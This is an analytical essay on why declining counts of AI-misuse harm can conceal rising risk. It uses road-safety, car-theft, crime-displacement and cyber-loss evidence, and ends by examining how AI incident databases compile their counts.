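# Why falling counts of AI-enabled harm may not mean falling risk

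## What a count of harm measures

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as by writing fraudulent emails, cloning a relative's voice to ask for money, or breaking into computer systems. Police forces, regulators, companies and researchers count the resulting damage, and people tend to treat the counts as a measure of how dangerous the technology has become. Overall, the counts are rising. Globaia's *The Risks*, an online guide to AI dangers, reports 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Some narrower series have fallen, which could mean that attackers have grown weaker, but attackers may also have grown stronger while their targets became fewer or better defended, or their victims stopped reporting.

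Road-safety researchers faced the same problem decades ago, with better data. Between 1971 and 1990, traffic in Britain nearly doubled, while the number of children killed on the roads nearly halved. *One False Move*, a 1990 Policy Studies Institute study by Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg, argued that deaths had fallen largely because parents were keeping children away from roads that had become more dangerous. It rejected the usual interpretation that the roads had become much safer for children.

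Their evidence came from schools. *Children's independent mobility* (Shaw, Watson and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up from the same institute, repeats the main result: in 1971, 80% of the 7- and 8-year-olds in the English sample could go to school without an adult, and by 1990 only 9% could. *Children's Freedom and Safety* (Hillman and Adams, 2023) takes the comparison further back. Half as many children were dying on British roads each year as in 1923, despite a more than 25-fold increase in traffic. That fall in deaths would be a poor reason to conclude that the streets had become better places for children to play.

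The 9% needs a caveat, because Shaw and colleagues also tabulate permission to travel home from school alone, and on that measure the share of 7- and 8-year-olds fell from 80% in 1971 to 19% in 1990 and 6% in 2010. For primary-school children of all ages, it fell from 86% to 35% between the first two surveys. The researchers worked in five areas, which they did not pick at random, and each survey covered a single day, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The direction is much less uncertain. Between 1971 and 1990, the share of primary-school children who could cross main roads alone fell from 72% to 51%, the share who could take a local bus alone fell from 48% to 15%, and the share who went to school by car rose from 9% to 34%.

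The surveys show that children were meeting less traffic on foot. There is good but partial evidence that this is why fewer of them died. *A review of injury epidemiology in the UK and Europe*, which covers 48 articles, attributes the 1985–1995 fall in child injury deaths in England and Wales to changed travel patterns. But over much of that period, child pedestrian deaths per mile walked also fell, though by less than deaths per head of population, so the decline cannot be entirely due to children walking less.

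Comparisons between places are also hard to interpret. The Safe Routes Partnership, an American group that promotes walking and cycling to school, summarises a 2014 study of Toronto by Rothman and colleagues. The researchers found no significant link between the share of children who walked to a school and traffic injuries to children after allowing for population density and road design. One possible reason is that parents let children walk where the roads are safe. If so, the number of children on the street depends partly on the danger there, and nobody can separate the two using casualty counts alone.

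### The vocabulary of risk

Disaster planners have separate terms for the factors that the British road statistics combined. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, treats disaster risk as the result of a hazard affecting people and places that are exposed and vulnerable to it. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the presence of people, housing and other assets in the places where the hazard can strike. Vulnerability is the set of characteristics that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. A river that floods an empty valley every spring is a serious hazard but a small risk, because no people or assets are exposed to it. In the road-safety case, traffic was the hazard, and exposure changed the most.

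For AI misuse the same words need somewhat narrower meanings, so that they can carry numbers:

- **Hazard** is the potential to cause harm, here mainly what attackers using AI are able and inclined to do, whether or not harm follows.
- **Exposure** is the number of people, systems or transactions that the hazard can reach.
- **Vulnerability** is the chance that an exposed target comes to harm when somebody attacks it.
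- **Severity** is the amount of damage in each harmful event.
- **Reporting rate** is the share of harmful events that reach the record.

Risk is the likelihood and severity of future harm, given hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, while realized harm is damage that has already happened. *Disaster risk information* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, calls for information on hazards, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, which is a community's means of coping. A count of past harm does not measure any of these separately.

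A count of harm doesn't measure severity, so a stolen password and a hospital shutdown carry the same weight. PreventionWeb calls the risk from frequent, low-severity events extensive and the risk from rarer, high-severity events intensive. Frequent small events make up most of almost any count. The count may therefore fall while losses rise if attackers replace many small attacks with a few large ones.

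Reporting was a minor worry with British road deaths, since a child's death rarely goes unrecorded, but it is a major one with AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from epidemiology, where investigators also see only some of the cases. It argues that a raw count of AI incidents mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely AI systems are used, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, defined as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It adds that databases built on news stories catch only a fraction of AI harms and lean towards sudden, dramatic events covered in English.

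"Vulnerability" and "exposure" have other meanings in computer security. A "vulnerability" there is usually a defect in a program, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) notes that security specialists use "exposure" for an incident that has already happened. It is clearer to call the defect a software flaw and keep "vulnerability" for the chance of harm.

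"Hazard" is easier to misread, because AI policy has its own official definition of the word. The OECD, an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, set it out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which sorts events by whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", in the wording that beSpacific reproduces. According to Globaia's summary, hazards include near-misses, and "use" of a system includes its misuse.

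The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event or set of circumstances, which someone can log and count. Disaster planners use it to mean a standing potential for harm, which can grow for years without producing anything to log. The OECD's public monitor plots incidents and hazards together, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, so a rise on its chart may include events in which nobody was harmed. From here on, "hazard" has the disaster planners' meaning.

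### Four factors in one number

With the terms fixed, any count of harm from attacks breaks into four factors:

recorded harms = exposed targets × attacks per target × chance of success × reporting rate

The equation is true by definition. Attacks per target is the number of attacks divided by the number of targets, the chance of success is harms divided by attacks, and the reporting rate is records divided by harms. Multiply them and everything cancels except the records. To get recorded losses, multiply again by mean severity, the average damage per recorded harm. (If victims report large losses more often than small ones, that average will be too high for the harms that nobody recorded.)

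Hazard is split between two terms, attacks per target and the chance of success. Attacks per target depends on how many attackers there are and how active they are. The chance of success depends on both the attackers' tools and the target's defences. A computer therefore becomes more vulnerable, in the sense that an attack is more likely to succeed, when attackers get a better tool, even if the computer itself hasn't changed.

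The factors can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, 100,000 computer systems run a flawed program. Attackers try each system once a year and succeed 2% of the time, causing 2,000 harms. Most owners then install a patch, which cuts the number of exposed systems to 30,000. Patching is a form of hardening, which means any change that makes a target harder to harm. Over the same period, better attack tools raise the success rate to 4%, but harms still fall to 1,200 a year because fewer systems are exposed.

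| | Exposed systems | Attacks per system | Chance of success | Harms | Reporting rate | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 100,000 | 1 | 2% | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| After patching, with better attack tools | 30,000 | 1 | 4% | 1,200 | 40% | 480 |
| All systems exposed again | 100,000 | 1 | 4% | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 |

A large cut in exposure can hide a great deal of progress by attackers. Here, harms have fallen by 40% even though each attack on an exposed system is now twice as likely to succeed, because only 30% as many systems are exposed (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). With only 30,000 systems still exposed, the chance of success would have to pass 6.7%, more than three times its old level, before the yearly total rose above 2,000 again.

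Changes in the reporting rate can also distort the trend in recorded harms. Suppose harms fall by 40%, from 2,000 to 1,200. If half are reported throughout, recorded harms also fall by 40%, from 1,000 to 600. Mengesha and colleagues put more trust in trends than in absolute levels because a constant bias does not affect the percentage change. But if the reporting rate slips from 50% to 40%, recorded harms fall by 52%, from 1,000 to 480, and nearly a quarter of that drop comes from the lower reporting rate.

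Whether the rate of harm rises or falls can depend on the denominator, the quantity by which the count is divided. Dividing the harms by all 100,000 systems that run the program gives a rate that falls from 2% to 1.2%, while dividing them by only the systems still exposed gives a rate that doubles from 2% to 4%. Both rates are correct. An insurer that covers every owner of the program would want the lower one to predict next year's claims. Anyone who wants to know what attackers have become capable of needs the higher one, and must know how many systems are exposed to calculate it.

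Mengesha and colleagues base their scheme on that second kind of rate. They estimate the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure, then classify each case by whether the two are rising or falling. A case is "escalating" when both rise, "receding" when both fall, and "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per unit of exposure falls. It is "concentrating" when exposure falls but harm per unit of exposure rises, as with the patched software. Mengesha and colleagues advise leaving a case unclassified when the data cannot support even a rough estimate. This will often be appropriate for AI misuse, because exposure figures are seldom public.

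For simplicity, the example assumes one attack per system throughout, but attackers who have lost 70,000 targets may well spend the spare effort on the 30,000 they can still reach. People react to danger and opportunity, as the Toronto parents did, so a change in one factor tends to change the others.

### Present risk and latent risk

The fall from 2,000 harms to 1,200 is still real, not a statistical artefact. The owners of the 70,000 systems that were patched could together expect 1,400 harms a year before the patch and none after it. If nobody had installed it, the new tools would have caused 4,000 harms.

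The owners who did not patch are worse off. Harms to their 30,000 systems rose from 600 a year under the old tools to 1,200 under the new ones. Shaw and colleagues describe a similar effect on the roads, where parents who drove their children to school added to the traffic facing the children who still walked.

Present risk is the expected harm with today's exposure and defences. In the example, it has fallen to 1,200 a year. Latent risk is the expected harm if those defences lapsed, if attackers found a way round them, or if they failed to cover new targets. Suppose an update accidentally undoes the patch, or attackers find a second flaw in the same program that is just as easy to exploit. All 100,000 systems would be exposed again, this time to tools that work 4% of the time, and harms would reach 4,000, twice the original figure. In the road-safety case, latent risk is the harm that would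 have occurred if parents in 1990 had gone back to the habits of 1971 with nearly double the traffic.

The weight latent risk deserves depends on how likely the lapse is. If the probability that all the systems spend next year exposed is *q*, expected harm for the year is 1,200 × (1 − *q*) + 4,000 × *q*. This passes the old level of 2,000 when *q* exceeds about 29%. So if the patch is dependable, overall risk has fallen along with the count, but if there is a one-in-three chance of losing it, risk has risen even though last year's count was 40% lower. The count is the same in both cases, so it provides no information about *q*. Estimating *q* requires studying how long the defences last, how often attackers get past them, and who maintains them.

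### The trouble with "AI-enabled"

The example so far assumes that somebody knows which harms to count, an assumption that often fails for AI misuse. McGregor and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated", and in most cases they decide whether an event qualifies by whether someone is alleging this. The OECD's definition, which includes harms that AI causes "directly or indirectly", is about as broad. Broad wording suits a catalogue meant to collect cases, but it lets whoever describes an event determine whether it is counted.

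Victims are poorly placed to judge what part AI played in an attack. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email sees the email but not how the sender wrote it. Investigators may learn more, but attackers can use a language model for one step, such as translating a message or fixing code, and do the rest by hand. It is not obvious that such an attack should be counted together with one that software carried out from start to finish. Classifying an attack as AI-enabled also does not establish whether the harm would have happened without AI, which one would need to know to blame the technology for it.

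A count of AI-enabled harms therefore depends on two further factors, the share of harms in which attackers used AI and the share of those in which somebody recognised it. These shares can move in opposite directions. For example, if criminals use AI in 20% of 1,000 recorded frauds a year and investigators spot it in half of those cases, the official count is 100. A few years later, criminals might use AI in 80% of 1,000 frauds, but with output that is harder to tell from human work, so that investigators spot it in only one case in ten. The official count would then fall by a fifth, to 80, even though AI-enabled fraud had quadrupled.

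## How counts can fall while risk rises

A count of AI-enabled fraud can fall because investigators stop recognising when AI was used. Even a perfect record could mislead, because harms can become less frequent while the likelihood or severity of future harm rises. This can happen in four main ways: defences hold attackers back only temporarily, attackers move to other targets, rare disasters become more likely without occurring, and new capabilities take years to cause damage. Each depends on assumptions that may be false in a given case. Much of the best evidence comes from car theft and burglary, which criminologists have studied for far longer than AI misuse.

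### Defences that lapse or leave gaps

Hardening reduces what attackers achieve but may not change the attackers themselves. Risk can rise despite hardening only if the hazard persists or grows and the defence could fail or miss some targets. In the patched software example, harm fell while attackers improved, and it would have jumped to twice its old level if the patch had failed. Gaps in coverage matter even while a defence works. If a defence covers 90% of targets and stops 80% of the attacks on them, it prevents 72% of the harm (0.9 × 0.8), and the 10% of targets without it suffer 36% of what remains.

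American car security has gone through this cycle at least once. According to *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025), a 1968 federal standard required ignition locks in new cars, and the theft rate fell by about a third between 1970 and the early 1980s. Thieves then learned to break the steering column cover and force the lock with a large screwdriver. By a 1986 estimate, this technique accounted for perhaps 80% of thefts. The theft rate rose to a new peak in 1991.

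The next defence, the electronic immobiliser, lasted much longer. It prevents the engine from starting without a coded signal from the key. Immobilisers spread through the American fleet from 1986, and between 1990 and 2020 the theft rate fell by 80%. In the 2020s, thieves began exploiting a security flaw in Hyundai and Kia cars, and thefts spiked until the makers issued a software update. Marginal Revolution's *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023) argues that the lack of protection on these cars "swamped" any effect of policing or imprisonment. Evidently, either there were still people willing to steal cars after three decades of falling theft, or new thieves appeared quickly once stealing became easy.

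### Attackers who move elsewhere

Hardening can also cause displacement, in which attackers move to other targets, methods, places or times. Card fraudsters, for example, moved online after banks issued chip cards. A simple model of choice explains why attackers move. An attack is worth *p* × *G* − *c* to the attacker, where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, and *c* represents the money, effort and risk of arrest involved. The attacker picks the target worth most, or gives up if something else is worth more. This assumes that attackers know roughly what each target is worth and can switch without much trouble.

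For example, an online thief might have a 10% chance of taking $5,000 from a small firm, at a cost of $100 per attack, or a 4% chance of taking $10,000 from a larger firm, at a cost of $150. The average profit per attack is $400 at small firms and $250 at larger ones, so the thief attacks small firms. Better login checks then cut the chance of success at small firms to 3%. The average profit there drops to $50, so the thief moves to larger firms, unless honest work would pay more than $250 in the same time. Over 100 attacks, successful thefts fall from 10 to 4, but the amount stolen falls only from $50,000 to $40,000.

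More generally, suppose hardening prevents *N* harms with an average loss of *L*, and a share *d* of them reappears elsewhere with an average loss *s* times as large. Then:

change in count = −*N* × (1 − *d*)

change in total loss = −*N* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *s*)

The count falls whenever *d* is less than 1, but total loss rises if *s* is greater than 1/*d*. In the example, *d* is 0.4 and *s* is 2, so the count falls by 60% and losses fall by 20%. If only a quarter of the prevented harms reappeared, each would have to cause more than four times as much loss as before for the hardening to increase total loss.

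The same model implies a limit on how bad displacement is likely to get. The thief at first chose small firms, so larger firms cannot have offered more money per attack unless they also cost more to attack. Total damage is most likely to rise when victims lose far more than attackers gain, as when an attack for a modest ransom shuts down a hospital, or when stronger defenses lead attackers to discover a lucrative method they had overlooked.

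Displacement can also make harm less visible. If offenders replace each prevented crime with an equally harmful one that victims report half as often, the recorded count halves even though total harm is unchanged.

### What crime-prevention studies found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested the common assumption that displacement is inevitable. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for instance with better locks, rather than trying to change the offender. They also looked for the opposite effect, a fall in crimes that the measure did not target, which Clarke and Weisburd call diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that this happens because offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, or because they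 overestimate how unrewarding the crime has become.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, breaks down the results by what might have shifted:

| Possible shift | Number of tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
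| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion of benefits each appeared in about a quarter of the tests. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the sizes of the effects, any displacement to nearby places tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved. Older reviews came to similar conclusions. Of 33 studies that John Eck reviewed in 1993, only three found substantial displacement.

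This is strong evidence against the idea that crime simply moves to nearby places, but weaker evidence about online crime. Tests of place make up nearly half the total and account for most of the diffusion. In the other 300 tests, displacement was more common than diffusion, at 28% to 17%. Online attackers seldom care where their victims live, so shifts in target and method matter most for AI misuse, and researchers tested for those much less often.

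The percentages are also shares of tests, not of crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each test contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the figures are only a general guide. The tests may have missed offenders who switched to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

Still, some cases suggest that attackers don't always move on. Tighter security at cash machines in New York City and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced crime there, with no sign of a shift to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, again with no sign of a shift to other crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains such results partly by the fact that offenders tend to stick to the methods and places they know, and that learning new ones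 takes time. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to switch.

AI could loosen some of these limits. A fraudster who speaks one language can use a language model to write to victims in another, and a beginner can ask one for help with unfamiliar software. Guerette and Bowers's evaluations all predate such tools, so they can't show how much difference this makes.

Immobilisers allow a cleaner test of displacement, because the law determined which cars had them. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) followed 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, comparing the theft rates of cars made before and after the device became standard. They adjusted for the model, the age of the car and the calendar year. Cars with the device had a theft rate 72% lower than cars without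 it. Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to unprotected cars, whose theft rate was 26% higher once protected ones came onto the market. After allowing for this, they estimated a net reduction of 46%, so displacement accounted for roughly a third of the apparent benefit.

These figures are rough. The displacement estimate has a standard error half its size, and the paper's percentages are unconverted logarithmic coefficients, which exaggerate large falls. The exact conversions are 51% for the gap, 30% for the rise in theft of unprotected cars and 37% for the net reduction. Either way, some thieves moved to older cars, but theft fell a great deal overall. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves moved to motorcycles, whose theft rate was falling throughout.

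Immobilisers protected expensive cars least. The estimated reduction in theft was around 70% for the two cheapest classes of car, about a third for the middle classes, and only 16% for executive cars, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Executive cars cost about five times as much as city cars, so the total value of stolen cars must have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of thefts. This fits the view of police investigators that immobilisers mostly stopped joyriders, while professional thieves carried on.

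In the United States, General Motors began fitting immobilisers to its most-stolen models in 1986. Farrell compared these with similar models that lacked the device, using records of 141,385 thefts between 1983 and 1995. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, the average theft rate of the General Motors models fell by 78%, from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000 vehicles, while that of the comparison group fell by 4%. If thieves had moved in large numbers to similar models, the comparison group's theft rate should have risen sharply, but it rose only temporarily, around 1991. Theft rates did increase for Chrysler and Honda in the early 1990s, which Farrell attributes to partial displacement.

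Farrell also argues that displacement fades with time. In the first few years after a defence appears, thieves can still find plenty of unprotected cars. Twenty years after immobilisers came onto the market, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, so thieves had to search much harder for an unprotected car. On this view, the Dutch estimate of displacement is too high for the long run, because it mostly reflects years when many older cars still had no immobiliser.

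### Disasters that have not happened yet

The number of harms can fall while the expected loss rises, because a rare disaster barely affects the count but can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose that attackers cause 1,000 harms a year, each costing $10,000, and that there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a $1 billion disaster. The expected annual loss is $15 million, of which $10 million comes from the ordinary harms and $5 million from the possible disaster. A few years later, the ordinary harms have fallen by 30% to 700 a year, but the annual chance of a disaster has risen to 1.5%. The expected loss is now $7 million plus $15 million, or $22 million, which is 47% higher than before.

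This requires that a disaster on such a scale is possible and that its probability can rise while small harms become rarer. Both are plausible for AI misuse, since filters that catch clumsy mass fraud may do nothing against a skilled intrusion into a power grid. But both need separate evidence, which annual loss figures will rarely provide, because in 98.5% of years no disaster occurs and recorded losses are $7 million, which looks like an improvement on $10 million.

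When disasters are rare, a few quiet years are likely whether or not the risk has risen, so they are weak evidence either way. If a disaster strikes at random once every 20 years on average, the chance of five years without one is *e*^(−5/20), or about 78%. In the example above, the chance of five quiet years was 98% under the old risk and 93% under the new one.

A record with no disasters still puts an upper bound on their rate. After *T* years without one, the bound is about 3/*T* a year at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing none (*e*^−3 is about 0.05). After five quiet years, the bound is 0.6 a year, or one disaster every 20 months. Ruling out a rate of 1.5% a year would take 200 quiet years at constant risk, and the risk would not stay constant if attackers were improving. Pooling data from many companies or countries shortens the wait,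 but by less than it seems if they depend on the same software and could fail together.

### How uneven cyber losses are

Studies of cyber losses suggest the example is plausible. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examined a commercial database of 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020, of which 4,667 had a recorded financial loss. About 5% of those losses exceeded $10 million, and 0.17%, or roughly eight events, exceeded $1 billion.

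The 858 malicious data breaches with a recorded loss had a median loss of $0.5 million but a mean of $22 million, for a total of about $19 billion. The smaller half of these breaches therefore accounted for at most about 1% of the total loss. A defence that prevented all the breaches in that half would have halved the count but left nearly all the damage.

These losses are not a random sample. Only 3.5% of the events had a loss figure, more than 80% of the organisations were American, and companies are reluctant to report attacks. The database draws on news stories and regulators' records, which may over-represent large losses. The real distribution could therefore be less extreme, but it would have to be very different for the number of breaches to be a good guide to their cost.

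Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when extreme values are more likely than they would be under an exponential distribution, where the probability of larger losses shrinks quickly. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found that the chance of a personal data breach exposing at least *V* identities was proportional to 1/*V*^*b*, with *b* about 0.7. Breaches exposing at least ten times as many identities were therefore about a fifth as common (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and each tenfold size range accounted for about twice as many exposed identities as the range below it.

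When *b* is less than 1 and sizes have no upper limit, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of past breaches keeps rising as more arrive, because eventually one is far larger than all the others. Maillart and Sornette calculate that total losses would grow in proportion to *t*^(1/*b*), so doubling the period would multiply losses by about 2.7. They also found that the largest possible breach grows in proportion to the organisation's size to the power 1.3. If two equal organisations merged their records, attackers would have one target instead of two, but the largest possible breach would be about 2.5 times as big.

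The mean may not really be infinite. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that some types of loss were consistent with an infinite mean. But *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) points out that breaches have a natural maximum, on the order of tens of billions of records. For hacking breaches since 2014, a power law with an upper limit and a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, both fitted the data well, and the data were not enough to distinguish between them.

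A few very large breaches make up much of the total under either distribution, so the dispute matters less than it might seem for interpreting a count. The 2019 study also found significantly faster growth among breaches of more than a million records than among those of more than 10,000, a difference that a simple count of breaches would miss.

### Damage that arrives late

When a new tool makes attackers capable of a harm, that harm takes time to appear in records. Attackers have to adopt the tool, victims have to discover what happened, and somebody has to report it. Counts can fall in the meantime, then rise if attackers adopt the tool before defenders catch up.

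Suppose a new tool doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, from 2% to 4%, but attackers use it in only 5% of attacks in the first year. The average chance of success is then 2.1%. If defenders reduce the number of exposed targets by 20% in the same year, harm falls by 16% (0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84). Once attackers use the tool in every attack, harm will be 60% higher than at the start unless defences improve further.

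Inventing a way round a defence can take much longer than adopting one that already exists. Van Ours and Vollaard report that about ten years passed before Dutch car thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. In theft data up to 2008, immobilisers seemed as effective as ever. The new method required preparation and technical knowledge, which kept casual thieves from using it. AI models can supply technical knowledge, so such delays may become shorter.

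Reporting delays can make harm appear to fall when it is rising. Suppose 60% of harms are recorded in the year they occur and the rest a year later, and harms rise from 1,000 in the first year to 1,200 in the second. At the end of the second year, the first year's count is complete at 1,000, but the second year's is only 720, an apparent fall of 28%. Analysts can avoid this error by allowing the same reporting time for each year. Counts taken at the end of each year would be 600 and 720, showing the correct increase of 20%.

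If a tool has been cheap and widely available for years and damage has still not risen, delay becomes a less likely explanation. It becomes more likely that defences are working or that attackers have little use for the tool.

### When a fall in harm is a fall in risk

A sceptic could accept all of this arithmetic and still maintain that less harm usually means less risk. A town behind a sound flood wall is safer than it was before the wall was built, even if the river has risen. Similarly, if a defence is durable and covers nearly everyone, latent risk describes conditions that almost no one faces.

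Car theft supports this view better than it supports the pessimist's. Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley (2011), in *The effectiveness of vehicle security devices*, found that British cars with central locking and an immobiliser were up to 25 times less likely to be stolen than cars with no security. In the United States, thieves found weaknesses in early immobilisers, but manufacturers replaced those immobilisers with better ones, and theft kept falling for decades. An insurer who based premiums on the skill of the best thieves and ignored the falling number of claims would have overcharged drivers for most of that time.

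Defences may even reduce the hazard itself. Farrell describes car theft as a "debut crime", an easy offence that adolescents learn from before moving on to others, so making it harder could stop some criminal careers from starting. This is a hypothesis, and the Kia and Hyundai thefts suggest that new offenders can learn quickly when a target is easy enough. But if it is right, the usual definition of latent risk overstates the danger, because some of the people it expects to exploit a lapse in defences never became offenders.

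Researchers also disagree about how much of the decline depended on immobilisers. Farrell attributes all of it to them. A British government report, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, estimates that they produced 25–50% of the fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013. If the decline came partly from a shrinking supply of thieves, at least some of it would last even if immobilisers stopped working.

A further objection is that claims of hidden danger can become unfalsifiable. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, notes that people can observe that a computer system is insecure, for instance by watching someone break into it, but no observation can establish that it is secure. Herley argues that nobody can therefore refute the claim that some defence is necessary. Experience can show that precautions are too weak but never that they are excessive, so they only accumulate. Similarly,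 someone who treats rising harm as proof of danger, and falling harm as proof that the danger has become hidden, has made a claim that no evidence could count against. Such a claim is empty, and it would justify unlimited spending on defence.

The sceptic's argument is right when its premises hold, and the evidence from cars shows that they can hold for decades, but it is less clear that they hold online. A car thief has to stand next to each car, whereas an attacker who defeats a widely used program can attack every copy within days. Immobilisers also became nearly universal because the law required them, while many defences against AI misuse are optional. These differences are reasons to check how durable and how widely used a defence is before treating a lower count as good news, though they don't show that risk is rising.

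### Observations that would tell the two apart

Criminologists partly address this problem by looking for "data signatures", patterns that should appear if better security caused a fall in crime and that would be hard to explain otherwise. Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis*, applied this method to two decades of survey data from England and Wales and concluded that household security had helped to cause the fall in burglary. Farrell and Brown (2016) list these signatures, among others: burglary fell as the number of households without security dropped steeply, several devices together protected a home much better than one, and the decline was mostly in forced entry through doors and windows. Farrell adds that attempted thefts of British cars fell later than completed ones, as expected if frustrated thieves kept trying for a while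 before giving up.

Signatures like these can establish that a defence caused the fall. They do not establish that the defence will last, or that attackers have not become more dangerous behind it. For that, other observations are more useful:

| Observation | If risk has fallen | If the count has fallen but risk has risen |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate among undefended targets | Steady or falling | Rising |
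| Attempted attacks, including failures | Falling, perhaps after a delay | Steady or rising |
| Harm when a defence lapses somewhere | Small rise, quickly reversed | Jump to above the level before the defence |
| Related crimes and neighbouring targets | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Very large losses and near misses | No more common | More common |
| Time attackers need to beat a new defence | Steady or lengthening | Shortening |

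No single row is decisive. Attempts can multiply because automation has made them easy, while risk falls because nearly all of them fail. Undefended targets can become safer for a while through diffusion of benefits, until attackers learn which targets the defence doesn't cover. In the Dutch data, theft of unprotected cars rose, which indicates displacement, but motorcycle theft did not rise, and total car theft fell substantially. These findings suggest that risk fell for most drivers and rose for people who owned older cars.

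A claim that risk has risen while counts have fallen is easier to test if its prediction is stated before anyone looks at the data. Suppose somebody claims that AI has made fraudsters more dangerous even though recorded fraud at a country's largest banks has fallen because they now delay suspicious payments. If so, customers of banks that do not delay payments should be losing more to fraud each year, after allowing for changes in how many people use those banks and how often they report fraud. If those customers are also losing less, the prediction was wrong, and whoever made the claim needs other evidence that the danger has grown.

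## AI incident databases tested against official records

Checking a prediction like that requires a record of harm that doesn't depend on who happened to be looking, and AI misuse mostly lacks one. The two best-known public records, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, both start from news stories, so their totals depend on what journalists publish as well as on what attackers do. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to see how much reliance on news coverage affects the totals, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions.

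### From news story to incident

The AIID opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news report, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for it to qualify. Booth (2026) explains in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the editors then merge all reports of one event into a single numbered incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. According to the report, editing by hand produces better records but slows additions.

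The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to collect news in many languages and group articles about the same event. Its totals are much higher. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, a new monthly peak, and averaged 326 a month over six months. The OECD's full list also includes what it calls hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. The list held about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. One December entry concerns a warning that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices, and a September entry concerns a warning by China's minister of state security. The total therefore includes predictions as well as harms.

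Merging reports removes duplicates, but a single incident can then be almost any size. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, and another covers an investment scam network spread across 15,500 web domains. By contrast, two sets of fake airport videos from Kosovo's election campaign have separate entries because one set shows voters who supported the politician Albin Kurti and the other shows voters who opposed him. If scammers merged into fewer, larger networks, the number of entries could fall while the number of victims rose.

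Counts also depend on how editors spend their time. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, noticed reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that such clusters partly reflect what editors chose to research. Atherton's similar searches of Balkan news sources in the previous quarter turned up fake medical endorsements from 2024.

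The AIID is adding entries faster. It added 101 from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three three-month periods. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1828, up 210 in three and a half months. These figures reflect when editors created the entries, which can be long after the event. One entry from the summer of 2026 describes a wrongful arrest in June 2021. Totals for past years therefore keep growing, and an apparent fall in the latest year may disappear once editors catch up.

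### Falls inside a rising total

The AIID's annual total dipped in 2022, shortly before its steep rise. Stanford HAI does not explain the dip, and it may not need much explanation. The database was recording about 100 incidents a year, so chance alone would typically move the total by about ten in either direction. The total could move further if editors had less time for a few months or journalists had other stories to cover. Treating the dip as evidence that AI became safer in 2022 would be a mistake.

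OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some took a growing share of coverage, some a declining share, and some came and went. A theme's share can decline while its count rises. When a total grows by 55%, as the AIID's did between 2024 and 2025, a theme's count falls only if it loses more than 36% of its share. Similarly, the OECD observes that across its monitor as a whole, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news than before.

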